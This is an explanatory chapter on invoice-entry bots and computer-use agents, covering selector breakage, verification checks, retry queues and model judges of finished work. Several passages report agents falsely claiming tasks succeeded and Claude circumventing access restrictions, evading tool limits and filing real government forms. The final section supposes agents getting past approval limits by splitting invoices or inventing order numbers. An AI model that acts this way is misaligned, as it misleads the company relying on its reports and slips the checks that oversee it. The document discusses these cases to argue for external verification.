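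The bot can also make the same comparison before every invoice and stop if anything looks unfamiliar. In the earlier example, it would have stopped at the Discount box before saving anything for $45,017. But it would also raise false alarms, because a harmless pop-up such as a holiday notice would stop it too. Pop-ups that appeared or disappeared caused 53 of Hammoudi's 1,065 breakages.

Someone then has to restart or repair the bot. According to The Enterprisers Project, Digital Workforce, a firm that runs bots for clients, sells different levels of service based on how long a client can wait, such as whether a bot that fails on Friday can stay broken until Monday. Zhang and colleagues advise test teams to reserve 15 to 20 percent of the testing effort for maintenance, though they did not measure this figure.

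A language model can do some of the repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the code of each of the 98 broken scripts, the error message, and a screenshot with numbered elements. The model could propose up to five fixes per script. They report that it repaired 81 scripts, but their figures by cause add up to 80.

The researchers counted a repair as successful if any of the fixes got the script past the step where it had failed. That standard would be too lenient for an invoice bot, because a fix that types the amount into the Discount box also gets the script past the step. An automatic repair needs the same testing and approval as any other change to the script.

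Replacing the screen with an API removes the selectors. The program sends the amount under a field name, so the position of the box on the form doesn't matter. This is the most expensive option and isn't always possible, and API field names can also change. The bot's repair history can help with the decision, because a bot that a developer has to fix every month may end up costing more than the integration project it was meant to avoid.

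### Agents on altered screens

A computer-use agent looks at the screen afresh on every run instead of relying on stored selectors that can break, so in principle a new label or a moved box should matter little. Several experiments have tested how far this is true.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 226 tasks. The 136 simple tasks use many versions of the same few controls, such as 20 date pickers, some that pop up, some that stay open and some that accept typing. The 90 complex tasks are longer jobs, such as copying data between forms or filing an expense report in imitations of business software. People with no experience of the applications completed 97.9 percent of the simple tasks and 61.2 percent of the complex ones. The five agents completed 67 to 85 percent of the simple tasks and 9 to 19 percent of the complex ones.

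The researchers work for the RPA vendor UiPath, and three of the five entries were UiPath's own agent running different language models. Two of these three had the best scores on both kinds of task. A program judged whether each task had succeeded by checking the final state of the application, which leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring, but UiPath also chose the tasks.

Each agent attempted the tasks at three screen resolutions. On the simple tasks, the success rates were:

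| Agent | 1024×768 | Full HD | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |

Such a change would not affect most bots that use selectors, because the page's code usually stays the same at any resolution. The agents had to click at coordinates, and they misjudged the positions more often on a larger screen. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the resolution constant on the agent's machine. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld.

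UI-CUBE shows that agents can handle many kinds of date picker, but it has no before and after versions of the same form, so it does not show what happens when a form changes after an agent has been entering invoices correctly for months. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) come closer to testing this. They rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most modelled on different periods of the web, and set the same 231 goals in every design. One old design has the search box at the bottom of the page, and some modern ones replace the search button with an icon or add pop-up advertisements.

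The agents were all built on open models, and those that worked from images were more vulnerable to the changes than those that read the page's text. After extra training on a single design, the text-based agents failed more easily when the design changed, because they had come to depend on one layout, much as a script does. Training on several designs helped. It raised the success rate of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4 to 37.7 percent, which is still far too low for office work.

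In *RealGUINoise* (2026), by contrast, visual disturbances on the screen reduced the success of three agents that click at coordinates by only 6.6 to 12.5 percent, with Anthropic's agent losing the least. Browser-Use, an agent that can also read the page's code, lost 41.4 percent. *RealGUINoise* treats these comparisons as exploratory because the agents differed in many other ways. Visual noise is also a different problem from a redesigned site, so neither study settles whether images or code are the safer basis for an agent. The scores are pass@k, which requires only one success per task, so they are weak evidence of consistency.

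Agents are also slow, so the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this. In one task, a security code changes from 5858 to 2860 while the model is deciding what to do next, and the agent types the old code. In another, a change elsewhere on the page moves the target, and a click at its old position misses. During those few seconds, an agent that clicks at coordinates has the same weakness as a coordinate bot. A selector bot normally looks up the element just before clicking, so the screen has much less time to change. If the element disappears in that time, Selenium raises an error and the script stops.

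Unlike most of these disturbances, a changed invoice form stays changed. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that existing robustness tests mostly use artificial or temporary changes, so lasting differences remain little studied. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises software designers to keep layouts stable and controls consistent so that agents work reliably, which is much the same advice testers give for scripts.

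*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is the most suitable experiment for this question. It includes 87 variants of tasks on imitation websites, 82 of which differ from the original in exactly one control. For example, a train date goes into a typed field instead of a pop-up calendar. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, so subtracting the success rate on the variants from the rate on the originals would show how much the new control reduces success. The paper defines this measure, but its public results combine originals and variants in one score.

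A published comparison checked what agents reported against what the websites recorded. One agent set-up reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the sites' logs showed only 59 percent as finished. Because this agent reported success every time, nobody could use its reports to find the failures.

### Carrying on or stopping

Suppose an update renames the Amount box "Total" and adds a box above it labeled "Amount before tax". A bot that looks for the exact label "Amount" stops at the first invoice. None of the 1,000 invoices is processed until a developer repairs the selector and someone approves the change, but the ledger contains no wrong amounts.

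An agent would probably work out that the amount now belongs in Total. The invoices would then go through on time, and nobody would have to repair anything. This would save considerable work for a company with dozens of bots and few developers, especially since most of the changes in the Waterloo study were too trivial to deserve a person's time.

But when the bot stopped, the company also found out that the form had changed. If the agent picks the wrong box for one invoice in twenty, about 50 wrong amounts a day reach the ledger, and each of those invoices is marked complete. The errors may also be scattered, because the agent can choose differently on different runs. A bot that finds the box by counting gets every invoice wrong in the same way, which a clerk is more likely to notice.

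A developer can instruct an agent to stop and ask when a form looks unfamiliar. This probably helps, but the agent has no copy of the earlier form unless someone provides one. The WebPageBench result is also a reason not to rely on agents to report their own problems.

It seems better to keep the alarm outside the agent. A short fixed program can read the form's labels every morning, compare them with the previous day's and send a message if they differ. The agent can then keep working while a person checks the first few invoices. This comparison takes little effort and would catch both the new label and the extra box. It would not show which box the agent used for a given invoice, so the company still has to check what the accounting system saved.

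## Checks the bot makes while it works

A bot can find out what the accounting system saved by reopening the invoice and reading it. This read-back comes last in a series of checks around each record. The earlier ones are worth more, because they stop a bad invoice before it reaches the ledger. For the invented company's bot, the full series might look like this:

```
check the work item: required fields, format, range, check digits
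open the new-invoice form; stop unless its title is "New invoice"
enter the supplier number; stop unless the right name appears beside it
type the other fields
read all the fields; stop unless they match the work item
click Save
copy the reference number from the confirmation screen; stop if none
search for that number, reopen the invoice and read the fields
stop unless they match the work item
mark the work item complete
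```

Each check has a gap, and the next one covers only part of it:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Supplier number with two digits swapped | Plausible amount misread from the invoice |
| Right screen and supplier | Another supplier's valid number | Wrong branch of a supplier whose branches share a name |
| Fields before saving | Lost keystroke that turns $1,000 into $100 | Value that the system alters while saving |
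| Confirmation and reference number | Form that the system rejects at once | Save that fails after the message |
| Read-back through the same screen | Invoice missing from the ledger | Amount in the wrong box, if the bot reads that box again |
| Database query | Amount in the wrong box | Plausible amount misread from the invoice |

### Before the bot clicks Save

Input validation checks only the work item. If the date is missing or the order number contains a letter, the invoice is a business exception and the bot doesn't need to open the form. A range check stops unusual amounts, such as those above $50,000. Alexiou (2020), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, warns that text recognition might miss the decimal point in an invoice for $1,000.00. The range check would stop the resulting amount of $100,000.

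A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others. Suppose the company numbers its suppliers with the Luhn formula, which payment cards also use. For supplier 4517, the formula doubles every second digit, starting from the right, so 7 becomes 14 and 5 becomes 10. It then adds up all the digits: 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 11. The check digit brings the total to a multiple of ten, so here it is 9 and the full number is 45179. If a clerk mistypes it as 45719, the total is 23 and the bot rejects the number. The formula catches any single wrong digit, and any swap of two neighbouring digits except 09 for 90 or 90 for 09.

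These checks don't catch an amount that is plausible but wrong. Suppose the invoice that ended up $900 too high was for $1,250, and text recognition read it as $2,150. The bot types $2,150, saves it and reads it back, and every comparison with the work item succeeds. The best defence is probably to check the amount against other figures on the same invoice. If the net amount and the tax don't add up to the total, the program has misread something.

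A large share of errors may arise before the bot starts typing. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a company's paper on software that fills in forms from phone calls, reports an audit in which people rechecked every field. They corrected at least one field in about 0.5 percent of the calls. In 60 percent of the calls that needed corrections, the fault lay in speech recognition or the surrounding software, and reading back the form would not have revealed it.

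How reliably a bot can check that it is on the right screen depends on what the developer tells it to look for. UiPath's *UI Element Exists*, for example, confirms that an element exists even if it is not visible, so a form hidden behind another window could pass. To check that the supplier is right, it helps to have the bot enter the supplier number, let the accounting system look up the name, and compare that name with the one on the invoice, because the bot did not type the name itself.

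RPA products already include a version of the next check. After typing into a box, UiPath by default verifies the result, for instance by looking for the expected text, and tries again if the text in the box is wrong. If the invoice that ended up $900 too low was for $1,000 and a zero was lost during typing, this check would have caught the error.

### Why a success message proves little

The invented bot relies on the confirmation screen, but in SAP R/3, an older accounting system, such a message could appear before the system had stored anything. Mastering SAP's *Update was terminated* explains that the program responds to the user quickly and passes the data to a background process, which may take up to five minutes on a slow system. If the update fails, the details go into an error log, and users often discover the failure at the end of the month, when their books don't reconcile.

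SAP describes such a case in a support note that also covers its newer product, S/4HANA. The document is missing from the accounting tables, and the only sign of it is a gap in the document numbers. The invented company's missing invoice could have disappeared the same way, even though the bot had a reference number for it.

A completed step is even weaker evidence. According to Infor's *Activity web click*, a documentation page for its RPA product, the click action continues after a failure unless the developer changes the setting. A bot could therefore fail to click Save and still reach the end of its script. In UiPath, by contrast, a typing error stops the run by default.

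A check can also come too early. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a separate program, which they could not reach, reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a test write succeeded before the fault returned. Without the interference, all 17 runs ended in a correct report.

If a system updates in the background, an early read-back would more likely raise a false alarm, because the invoice might not be there yet. It seems sensible to let the bot carry on, read back each invoice a few minutes later, and keep the item's status at "saved, unconfirmed" until then.

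### Reading the record back

A read-back through the same screen uses the same selectors, so it can repeat the original mistake. The bot that counts boxes, for example, typed 1200 into the new Discount box and the order number, 45017, into Amount. When it reopens the invoice, it counts the boxes the same way, reads 1200 as the amount and 45017 as the order number, and reports a match.

Dates can go wrong in the same way. A bot types 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, into a system that expects the month first. The system stores 4 March and displays it as 03/04/2026, which matches what the bot typed.

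A database query avoids both problems because it selects each value by its column name. It would return the amount as 45017 and the date, in the usual database format, as 2026-03-04. A search by reference number finds only the copy the bot has just saved, so the bot would need to search by supplier and invoice number to find earlier copies and expose the three duplicates that the retries created.

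However, someone has to know which tables to query. SAP's support note *Document $ $ does not exist in fiscal year $* describes a document that is present in one accounting table but missing from two others. The display screen reports that the document doesn't exist, but a query to the first table alone would have passed it. For important records, it may be worth checking both the screen and the tables.

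Many companies will not give a bot even direct read access to the accounting database. A standard report exported from the accounting system is a good substitute, because the bot can find values by column name instead of using the form's selectors. Neither method can catch the $1,250 invoice that was entered as $2,150, because the work item itself is wrong. To catch that error, the company needs a figure that never passed through the work item, such as the amount in the purchasing system or on the supplier's monthly statement. Companies usually compare such figures for a whole batch at once.

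### The same checks around an agent

If an agent replaces the script, nearly all of these checks can remain ordinary code. One program validates the work item and gives the agent the values to enter. After the agent finishes, another program queries the database and sets the status. The agent should not be able to mark an invoice complete.

The check before saving takes more care, because the agent decides when to click Save. The developer's program carries out the agent's clicks, so it can delay a click on Save until it has read the fields. It also has to block keyboard shortcuts that save the form. It is simpler to let the agent fill in the form and have fixed code save it.

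Some evidence suggests that a model should not make the small checks itself. In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge from screenshots whether the conditions for an action were met, such as whether a button was visible and enabled. When the conditions were met, GPT-4 recognised this only 36 percent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a script can usually read whether a button is enabled directly from the page's code.

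Agents' own reports are no substitute either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents. In 45 to 48 percent of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted; it might, for example, announce a refund that did not exist. Newer models also make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. In 53 percent of the reviews that left out at least one file, the agent claimed that the review was complete. Reviewing files differs from filling in forms, but the agents had a full record of which files they had opened.

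Some questions need judgement, especially whether a document is of the right kind. A payment reminder is not an invoice, but it may contain the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the word "invoice". A credit note looks much like an invoice but reduces what the company owes. Titles can mislead too, and in the breast-imaging study some did not match the contents. A model can read the document and choose from a short list, such as invoice, credit note, reminder or other. Fixed code can then reject any answer that is not on the list and send everything except invoices to a person.

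### Models as judges of finished work

A model can also look at a whole run and decide whether the agent completed the task. Wornow and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as part of ECLAIR, an early system for automating office work. They recorded people doing 30 tasks on websites, cut some recordings short, and asked the model which ones showed a finished task. It had 90 percent precision and 84 percent recall.

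Recall is the share of completed tasks that the model passes, and precision is the share of passed tasks that are complete. Suppose 50 of 100 recordings show a completed task. If the model passes 42 of those 50, its recall is 84 percent. If it also passes about 5 of the other recordings, 42 of the roughly 47 it passes are correct, so its precision is about 90 percent.

For checking invoices, the most important number is the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. In this example it is about 10 percent, but the rate depends on the split between complete and shortened recordings, which the paper doesn't give. If 80 of the 100 recordings were complete, then with the same precision and recall the judge would have accepted about 7 of the 20 failures, more than a third. The test was also fairly easy, because a shortened recording stops before the job is done, whereas an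 invoice with a wrong amount looks finished.

Later studies used harder failures and reported false-pass rates. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) had models judge about 1,300 runs by web and desktop agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Universal Verifier, which writes a list of criteria for each task and selects the screenshots relevant to each criterion. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) created failures by recording people carrying out two very similar instructions and swapping the recordings, so that every failure was competent work for the wrong request.

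These judges worked from screenshots and records of the run. The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can inspect the computer afterwards, including files and databases, and can decline to give a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. It is not allowed to accept the agent's own completion message as proof.

| Judge | Study | Failed runs passed | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
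| Gemini 2.5 Lite | Andrade and colleagues | 66% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Andrade and colleagues | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-5, two-step method | Andrade and colleagues | 13% | 15% |
| WebJudge, an older method | Rosset and colleagues | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | Rosset and colleagues | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lù and colleagues | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lù and colleagues | 10% | 28% |
| Screenshots only | Sun and colleagues | 28% | 25% |
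| VeriCUA | Sun and colleagues | 14% | 29% |

The rows come from different tasks, so only comparisons within the same study mean much. The Universal Verifier's figures are for 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. Its false-pass rate was 1 percent on another 140 runs, but its designer had used those runs to tune it. The VeriCUA figures are for OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22 percent of runs there, and the last column counts these as rejections. In the study's two other test environments, VeriCUA passed 5 and 8 percent of failed runs.

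Andrade and colleagues call the tendency to approve bad work "agreement bias". A majority vote over several answers did not remove it, and neither did using a judge from a different model family than the agent. Their two-step method helped more. The model is first given only the task and the opening screen, and describes what a good run should look like. It then looks at what the agent did.

Confident wording makes false claims of success harder to catch. Advani tested how well five models could tell false claims from true ones, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, because they took phrases such as "successfully updated" as evidence. A simple classifier based on word counts reached about 0.83, but it needs labelled examples to learn from and did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks.

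Access to stored data seems to help. On phone tasks, Sun and colleagues compared their judge with and without code that reads files and databases. With the code, the judge settled more cases and its false-pass rate stayed the same.

The studies by Andrade and Sun took their right answers mostly from fixed scripts that check the final state of the system. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of such scripts on OSWorld. The auditors found no failures among the runs that the scripts had passed, but the scripts had rejected around 35 valid runs. In one of these, the agent put a new column in position D and the script looked only at C. An invoice leaves less room for such choices, because each value belongs in one known field.

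The database query is therefore the better first check for the invented company. Of the 955 invoices marked complete, 6 are wrong. A query by supplier and invoice number would find no record for the missing invoice, two records for each of the three duplicates, and $100 where the work item has $1,000. It would miss only the misread amount, and it should raise hardly any false alarms. If the Universal Verifier's error rates on web tasks carried over to invoices, it would reject about 290 of the 949 correct ones. It would probably also miss the duplicates, since each one looks right on the screen.

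A query for the invoice can't show what else the agent did, such as changing the supplier's bank details. Unwanted side effects were also the type of failure that model judges in *AgentHorizon* identified least often. In one recording, a message went to the wrong Slack channel, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run while GPT-5.5 rejected it. If the accounting system logs changes, a fixed program can list every record altered under the agent's user name and flag anything other than a new invoice.

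## Work queues, exceptions and retries

When one of these checks stops the bot from finishing an invoice, the bot reports the failure and its type to the work queue. The queue's settings determine whether a bot tries again or a person takes over.

### The states of a work item

In UiPath's queues, an item, such as an invoice, starts as New and becomes In Progress when a bot picks it up. The script then marks it Successful or Failed. If the failure was an application exception and the queue has automatic retries switched on, UiPath changes the item's status to Retried and adds a new item to the queue for the next attempt.

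The invented company's list for one day could therefore have 1,020 entries for 1,000 invoices: 955 Successful, 45 Failed and 20 Retried. A manager who divides 955 by the number of entries gets a completion rate of 93.6 percent, instead of the correct 95.5 percent of invoices.

If the bot crashes, the invoice it was processing can remain In Progress. After about 24 hours, UiPath changes the invoice's status to Abandoned. Bots do not pick up Abandoned items by default, according to a reply in the forum thread *Queue status Changes*. These items also don't appear in a list of Failed items, so someone has to look for them separately.

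A person can review failed and abandoned items. UiPath lets a manager assign a reviewer, who then sets a separate review status. "In Review" only shows colleagues that someone is working on the item. "Verified" closes the item and blocks any further retry, while "Retried" puts a new copy in the queue for a bot.

Status names differ between products. ServiceNow's RPA software, for example, labels an item "In progress" while it waits for its next attempt, even though no bot is working on it.

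### The retry rule

ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub*, documentation last updated in March 2026, covers every combination of status, exception type and number of attempts. For a failed item, the rule comes down to this:

```
add 1 to the attempts count
if the exception type is "application"
   and the attempts count is below the maximum:
       wait for the set delay
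       make the item available to the bots again
otherwise:
       set the status to "Failed"
```

The invented company allows two attempts, so each of the 20 application exceptions gets one retry. The 40 business exceptions get none, and neither does a failure with no exception type. UiPath instead returns an error if a script reports a failure without giving the exception.

UiPath illustrates the two types of exception with a bot that copies employees' phone numbers into a financial application. If the application freezes, the bot can't find the phone number field, but a retry may succeed. If a phone number is missing a digit, the application rejects it every time.

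The documentation leaves the number of attempts to the customer. In *What you will do after more than 3 retries you carried out*, Salvi asked other Blue Prism users what should follow a third failure. One recommended having the bot restart the application before the last attempt, if not earlier, then marking the item as an exception after three attempts and moving on to the next case. The restart seems sensible because a bot that returns to the same frozen window will probably fail again. A delay between attempts helps for the same reason.

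Counting attempts separately for each item works badly when the whole system is down. If the accounting system is unavailable for half an hour and every attempt fails after ten seconds, the bot makes 180 attempts. At three attempts per invoice with no delay, it sends 60 good invoices to people. The same Blue Prism user warned against this and pointed to a template with logic for an unavailable system.

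A simple version pauses the bot after five application exceptions in a row and leaves the remaining invoices as New. At the usual rate of 20 in 1,000, five independent failures in a row would almost never happen.

### What a wrong label costs

If a developer labels a missing order number as an application exception, the bot retries an invoice that cannot succeed. With three attempts of 30 seconds each, the two retries for each of the 40 business exceptions would waste 40 minutes of the bot's time a day. That is a small loss, but each invoice also reaches a person later, especially if the delay between attempts is long. Some retries also cause wider problems. For example, many systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, which would stop the bot from processing every other invoice as well.

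If the bot makes the opposite mistake and reports every frozen program as a business exception, clerks also receive the 15 invoices that a retry would have completed. Their daily list grows from 45 to 60 invoices, and they find nothing wrong with the extra ones.

Developers can easily choose the wrong label, because different causes can produce the same error. In UiPath's example, the bot fails because it can't find the phone field. It would report the same error if the software maker had redesigned the form, and then retrying wouldn't help. Likewise, "supplier not found" may mean that the supplier is unknown or that the search results were still loading. It helps to have the bot check one more thing before it picks a label, such as whether the rest of the form is there.

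Some invoices only need to wait. A new supplier's record may be missing today because a colleague has not approved it yet. Retrying after five minutes won't help, and a clerk has nothing to repair. Both products can hold an item until a later time. In ServiceNow, a date set for an individual item overrides the queue's normal delay.

### When the program freezes after Save

The retry rule assumes that a failed attempt changed nothing in the accounting system. This assumption fails if the program freezes at the wrong moment:

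1. The bot fills in invoice 7731 from supplier 45179 and clicks Save.
2. The accounting system stores the invoice.
3. The program freezes before the confirmation screen appears.
4. The bot waits a minute, sees no confirmation and reports an application exception.
5. The item becomes available again.
6. A bot opens an empty form, enters the same invoice and saves it.
7. The confirmation screen appears, and the bot marks the item complete.

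The ledger now contains the invoice twice, and the company may pay it twice. At step 4 the bot could not detect that the invoice was already stored, because the screen looks the same whether the program froze just before or just after storing it. A bot that always retries will enter some invoices twice, and one that never retries will leave others out of the ledger unless someone follows up.

This is how the invented company gets its 3 duplicates a day, or about 750 a year over 250 working days. In the other 12 successful retries, the first attempt had saved nothing, so the retry was necessary.

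The queue shows little sign of this. When a retry succeeds in ServiceNow's product, the exception type goes back to blank, and of these fields only the attempts count still shows the earlier failure. A company with no better protection could check the ledger for just the completed items that took more than one attempt. It would then check 15 invoices a day instead of 955, although comparing the full queue with the ledger would also find the duplicates.

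It is better to prevent them. Before each retry, the bot searches the ledger for the invoice:

```
search for this supplier number and invoice number
if there is no record:
    enter the invoice and save it
if there is one record and its fields match the work item:
    mark the work item complete
otherwise:
    send the invoice to a person
```

Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Filling in a blank form and saving it is not idempotent, but the search makes the whole procedure nearly idempotent. In the example, the bot would find 3 of the 15 invoices already in the ledger, mark them complete and enter only the other 12. The queue would still list 955 completed invoices but the ledger would have only 954 new records, because one invoice marked complete never reached the ledger and the search does not correct that.

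The bot needs to search by a reference that belongs to only one invoice, which is normally the supplier number and invoice number together. The invoice number alone isn't enough, because two suppliers may both send an invoice 1001. The amount and date are worse, because a supplier can send two invoices for the same sum on one day. If the bot finds the same supplier and invoice numbers with a different amount, a person should look at the invoice, since the supplier may have sent a corrected version under the old number.

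A UiPath queue can also require every item to have a unique reference, which keeps the same invoice from entering the queue twice, for instance after a supplier emails it again. This does not stop one work item from producing two ledger records, so the bot still has to search the ledger.

Retrying too soon can also create duplicates. In SAP R/3, saving could continue in the background for up to five minutes after the success message. If the bot searches for the invoice after one minute, it may find nothing and enter it again, just before the first copy arrives. The delay before a retry should therefore be longer than the slowest save, and ten minutes would be enough here.

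Searching before every first attempt would also catch invoices that a supplier has sent twice or that a clerk has already entered. At five seconds per search, this would take 83 minutes a day, compared with under two minutes for searching only before the 20 retries. The extra searches are probably worthwhile if the bot has time to spare. A match on a first attempt is best treated as a business exception, since the bot has not tried to save that invoice before.

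Abandoned items carry the same risk. If the bot crashes after the confirmation screen but before it updates the queue, the invoice is in the ledger but its queue status is Abandoned. If a reviewer sends it back to the queue, the bot will enter a duplicate unless it searches the ledger first. UiPath lets a bot attach a progress note to an item while it runs. If the bot writes "about to save" just before clicking Save, the reviewer can see which abandoned invoices might already be in the ledger.

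Even if the bot searches first, a clerk could enter the same invoice in the seconds between the search and the bot's click on Save. Only the accounting system can prevent that duplicate, by rejecting a second record with the same supplier and invoice number. If the system offers such a rule, the company should turn it on. The bot can then look up the existing record when the system rejects a new one.

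### Working the exception list

In the Blue Prism forum post *What is your cleanest pattern for triaging queue exceptions before they hit*, taylor_brooks lists several ways to sort exceptions: a separate queue with time limits, labels for retryable and permanent failures, automatic routing of data errors to business staff, and daily or immediate review. The only reply recommends leaving exceptions in the main queue and filtering them by type. One reply is very little evidence, but a filter is probably enough for the 45 invoices that reach people each day.

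"Business exception" alone doesn't tell a clerk what to do, so the bot should add a reason code. The invented company's list might look like this:

| Reason code | Invoices | Goes to | Age limit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number missing | 18 | Accounts clerk | 2 days | Ask the buyer or supplier for it |
| Supplier not in the system | 12 | Supplier records team | 5 days | Check the supplier, then create a record or reject the invoice |
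| Order already closed | 6 | Buyer | 3 days | Reopen the order or reject the invoice |
| Amount above $50,000 | 4 | Supervisor | 1 day | Confirm or correct the amount |
| Failed after retry | 5 | RPA team | 1 day | Find the fault, then return the invoice to the bot |

Age limits matter because easy invoices tend to be processed first while difficult ones wait. The age should count from the day the invoice arrived. When a reviewer in UiPath sends an item back for another attempt, UiPath creates a new item, which looks a few minutes old even if the supplier has been waiting for a month. Each work item should therefore include the original arrival date.

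Once a clerk has found the missing order number, they can correct the work item and return it to the bot, which then runs all its usual checks. They can instead type the invoice into the accounting system themselves, which is quicker for one invoice but leaves the work item open. If a colleague later sends that item back to the bot, the bot will enter the invoice a second time. In UiPath, marking the item as Verified prevents this, because nobody can retry it afterwards.

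UiPath also prevents changes to an item's reviewer once the item has a review status. If the reviewer of an invoice then goes on holiday, the invoice may go unreviewed, so someone should check the list for items whose reviewer is away.

Reason codes also show which causes are worth removing. Missing order numbers, at 18 cases a day, are the obvious place to start. The company could ask the ten suppliers that most often omit the number to print it on their invoices. It could also add a rule to the bot, such as matching an invoice to the supplier's open order if there is only one and the amount is the same. The rule needs testing first, since it could attach an invoice to the wrong order.

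Lacity, Willcocks and Craig describe a similar change at a large European energy supplier in *Robotic Process Automation*, another of their 2015 studies with Blue Prism as launch sponsor. The supplier's billing system rejected implausible meter readings, such as one lower than the previous quarter's, and 25 to 30 people sorted them out. The company gave bots the repairs that followed clear rules and left the rest to people. The business case called for about 60 percent fewer staff on this task. The study calls the project highly successful but does not report how many of the bots' repairs were right.

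At the same company, the two people who ran the bots from a control room also passed change requests from the business departments to the developers. This gave clerks a way to report a frequent exception to someone who could change the rule behind it.

### How a backlog forms

A backlog grows whenever more exceptions arrive than people clear. If 45 arrive each day and the clerks clear 42, the backlog grows by 3 a day, which is easy to overlook in the first week. After 70 working days, 210 invoices are waiting. That is five days' work, so a new exception waits a week even if the clerks always take the oldest first.

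Clearing exactly 45 a day is not enough either. Suppose 35 exceptions arrive on Monday and 55 on Tuesday. The clerks finish early on Monday but can't start on Tuesday's exceptions, so 10 are left over on Tuesday evening. The clerks need some spare capacity, and the amount determines how fast they recover from a bad day. The table shows what happens if 100 exceptions arrive at once on top of the usual 45 a day.

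| Cleared per day | Spare capacity | Working days to clear 100 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | None, 3 short | Never |
| 45 | None | Never |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 60 | 15 | 7 |

Faulty repairs use up this capacity. If one in ten repaired invoices fails again and returns to the list, the clerks have to handle 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 cases a day. A team that can clear 50 a day then has no spare capacity, even though the number of new exceptions has not changed.

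A redesigned form can make the bot fail on all 1,000 of a day's invoices. A team with room for 5 extra cases a day would need 200 working days to clear them by hand. Those invoices should stay in the queue until a developer repairs the bot, which can then process them in hours. This is another reason to pause the bot during a general failure rather than mark each invoice as an exception.

The energy supplier also had a severe backlog, with some customers receiving bills up to two years late. It brought in hundreds of extra staff and used bots to handle the exceptions, and the backlog fell by more than two thirds. The study does not separate the effect of the bots from that of the extra staff, who may well have accounted for most of the reduction.

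### An agent with an invoice the bot would reject

A computer-use agent could clear part of the exception list. If an invoice has no order number, the agent might find the order for the same goods in the company's email and fill in the number. If the supplier seems unknown, the agent might find that the invoice uses a trading name and the accounting system has the legal one. Clerks make such repairs every day. If the agent handled half of the 40 business exceptions correctly, the daily list would shrink from 45 to 25.

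But some of these rejections protect the company. An unknown supplier may be a fraudster billing for goods that never existed, and an agent that creates a supplier record to get the invoice through removes the main obstacle to paying the bill. An agent could also get past the $50,000 limit by splitting one invoice into two, or make up an order number if the form accepts any number of the right length. Each of these would appear in the queue as a completed invoice.

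There is some evidence that agents work around obstacles like these. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and others in which it used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

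Some cases involved ordinary form-filling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's test agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents did this after their practice environments failed to load. If that account is right, an RPA bot in the same position would have reported an application exception and stopped. In another case, Claude sent made-up information to a police department through its online tip form.

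How often this happens is much less clear. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for its model Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. At that rate, an agent that processes 1,000 invoices a day, with 20 responses per invoice, would circumvent restrictions in fewer than two of its 20,000 daily responses.

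That estimate is very rough. Most of the monitored responses presumably involved no restriction, so the rate among the responses that did could be far higher. For the invented company, the relevant figure is how often the agent improvises on the 60 invoices a day that hit a problem on the first pass.

Agents can also fail to stop without breaking any rule. An agent that reports every task as finished, as one did on the WebPageBench sites, sends nothing to a person, so an exception list is useful only if the agent records its failures there.

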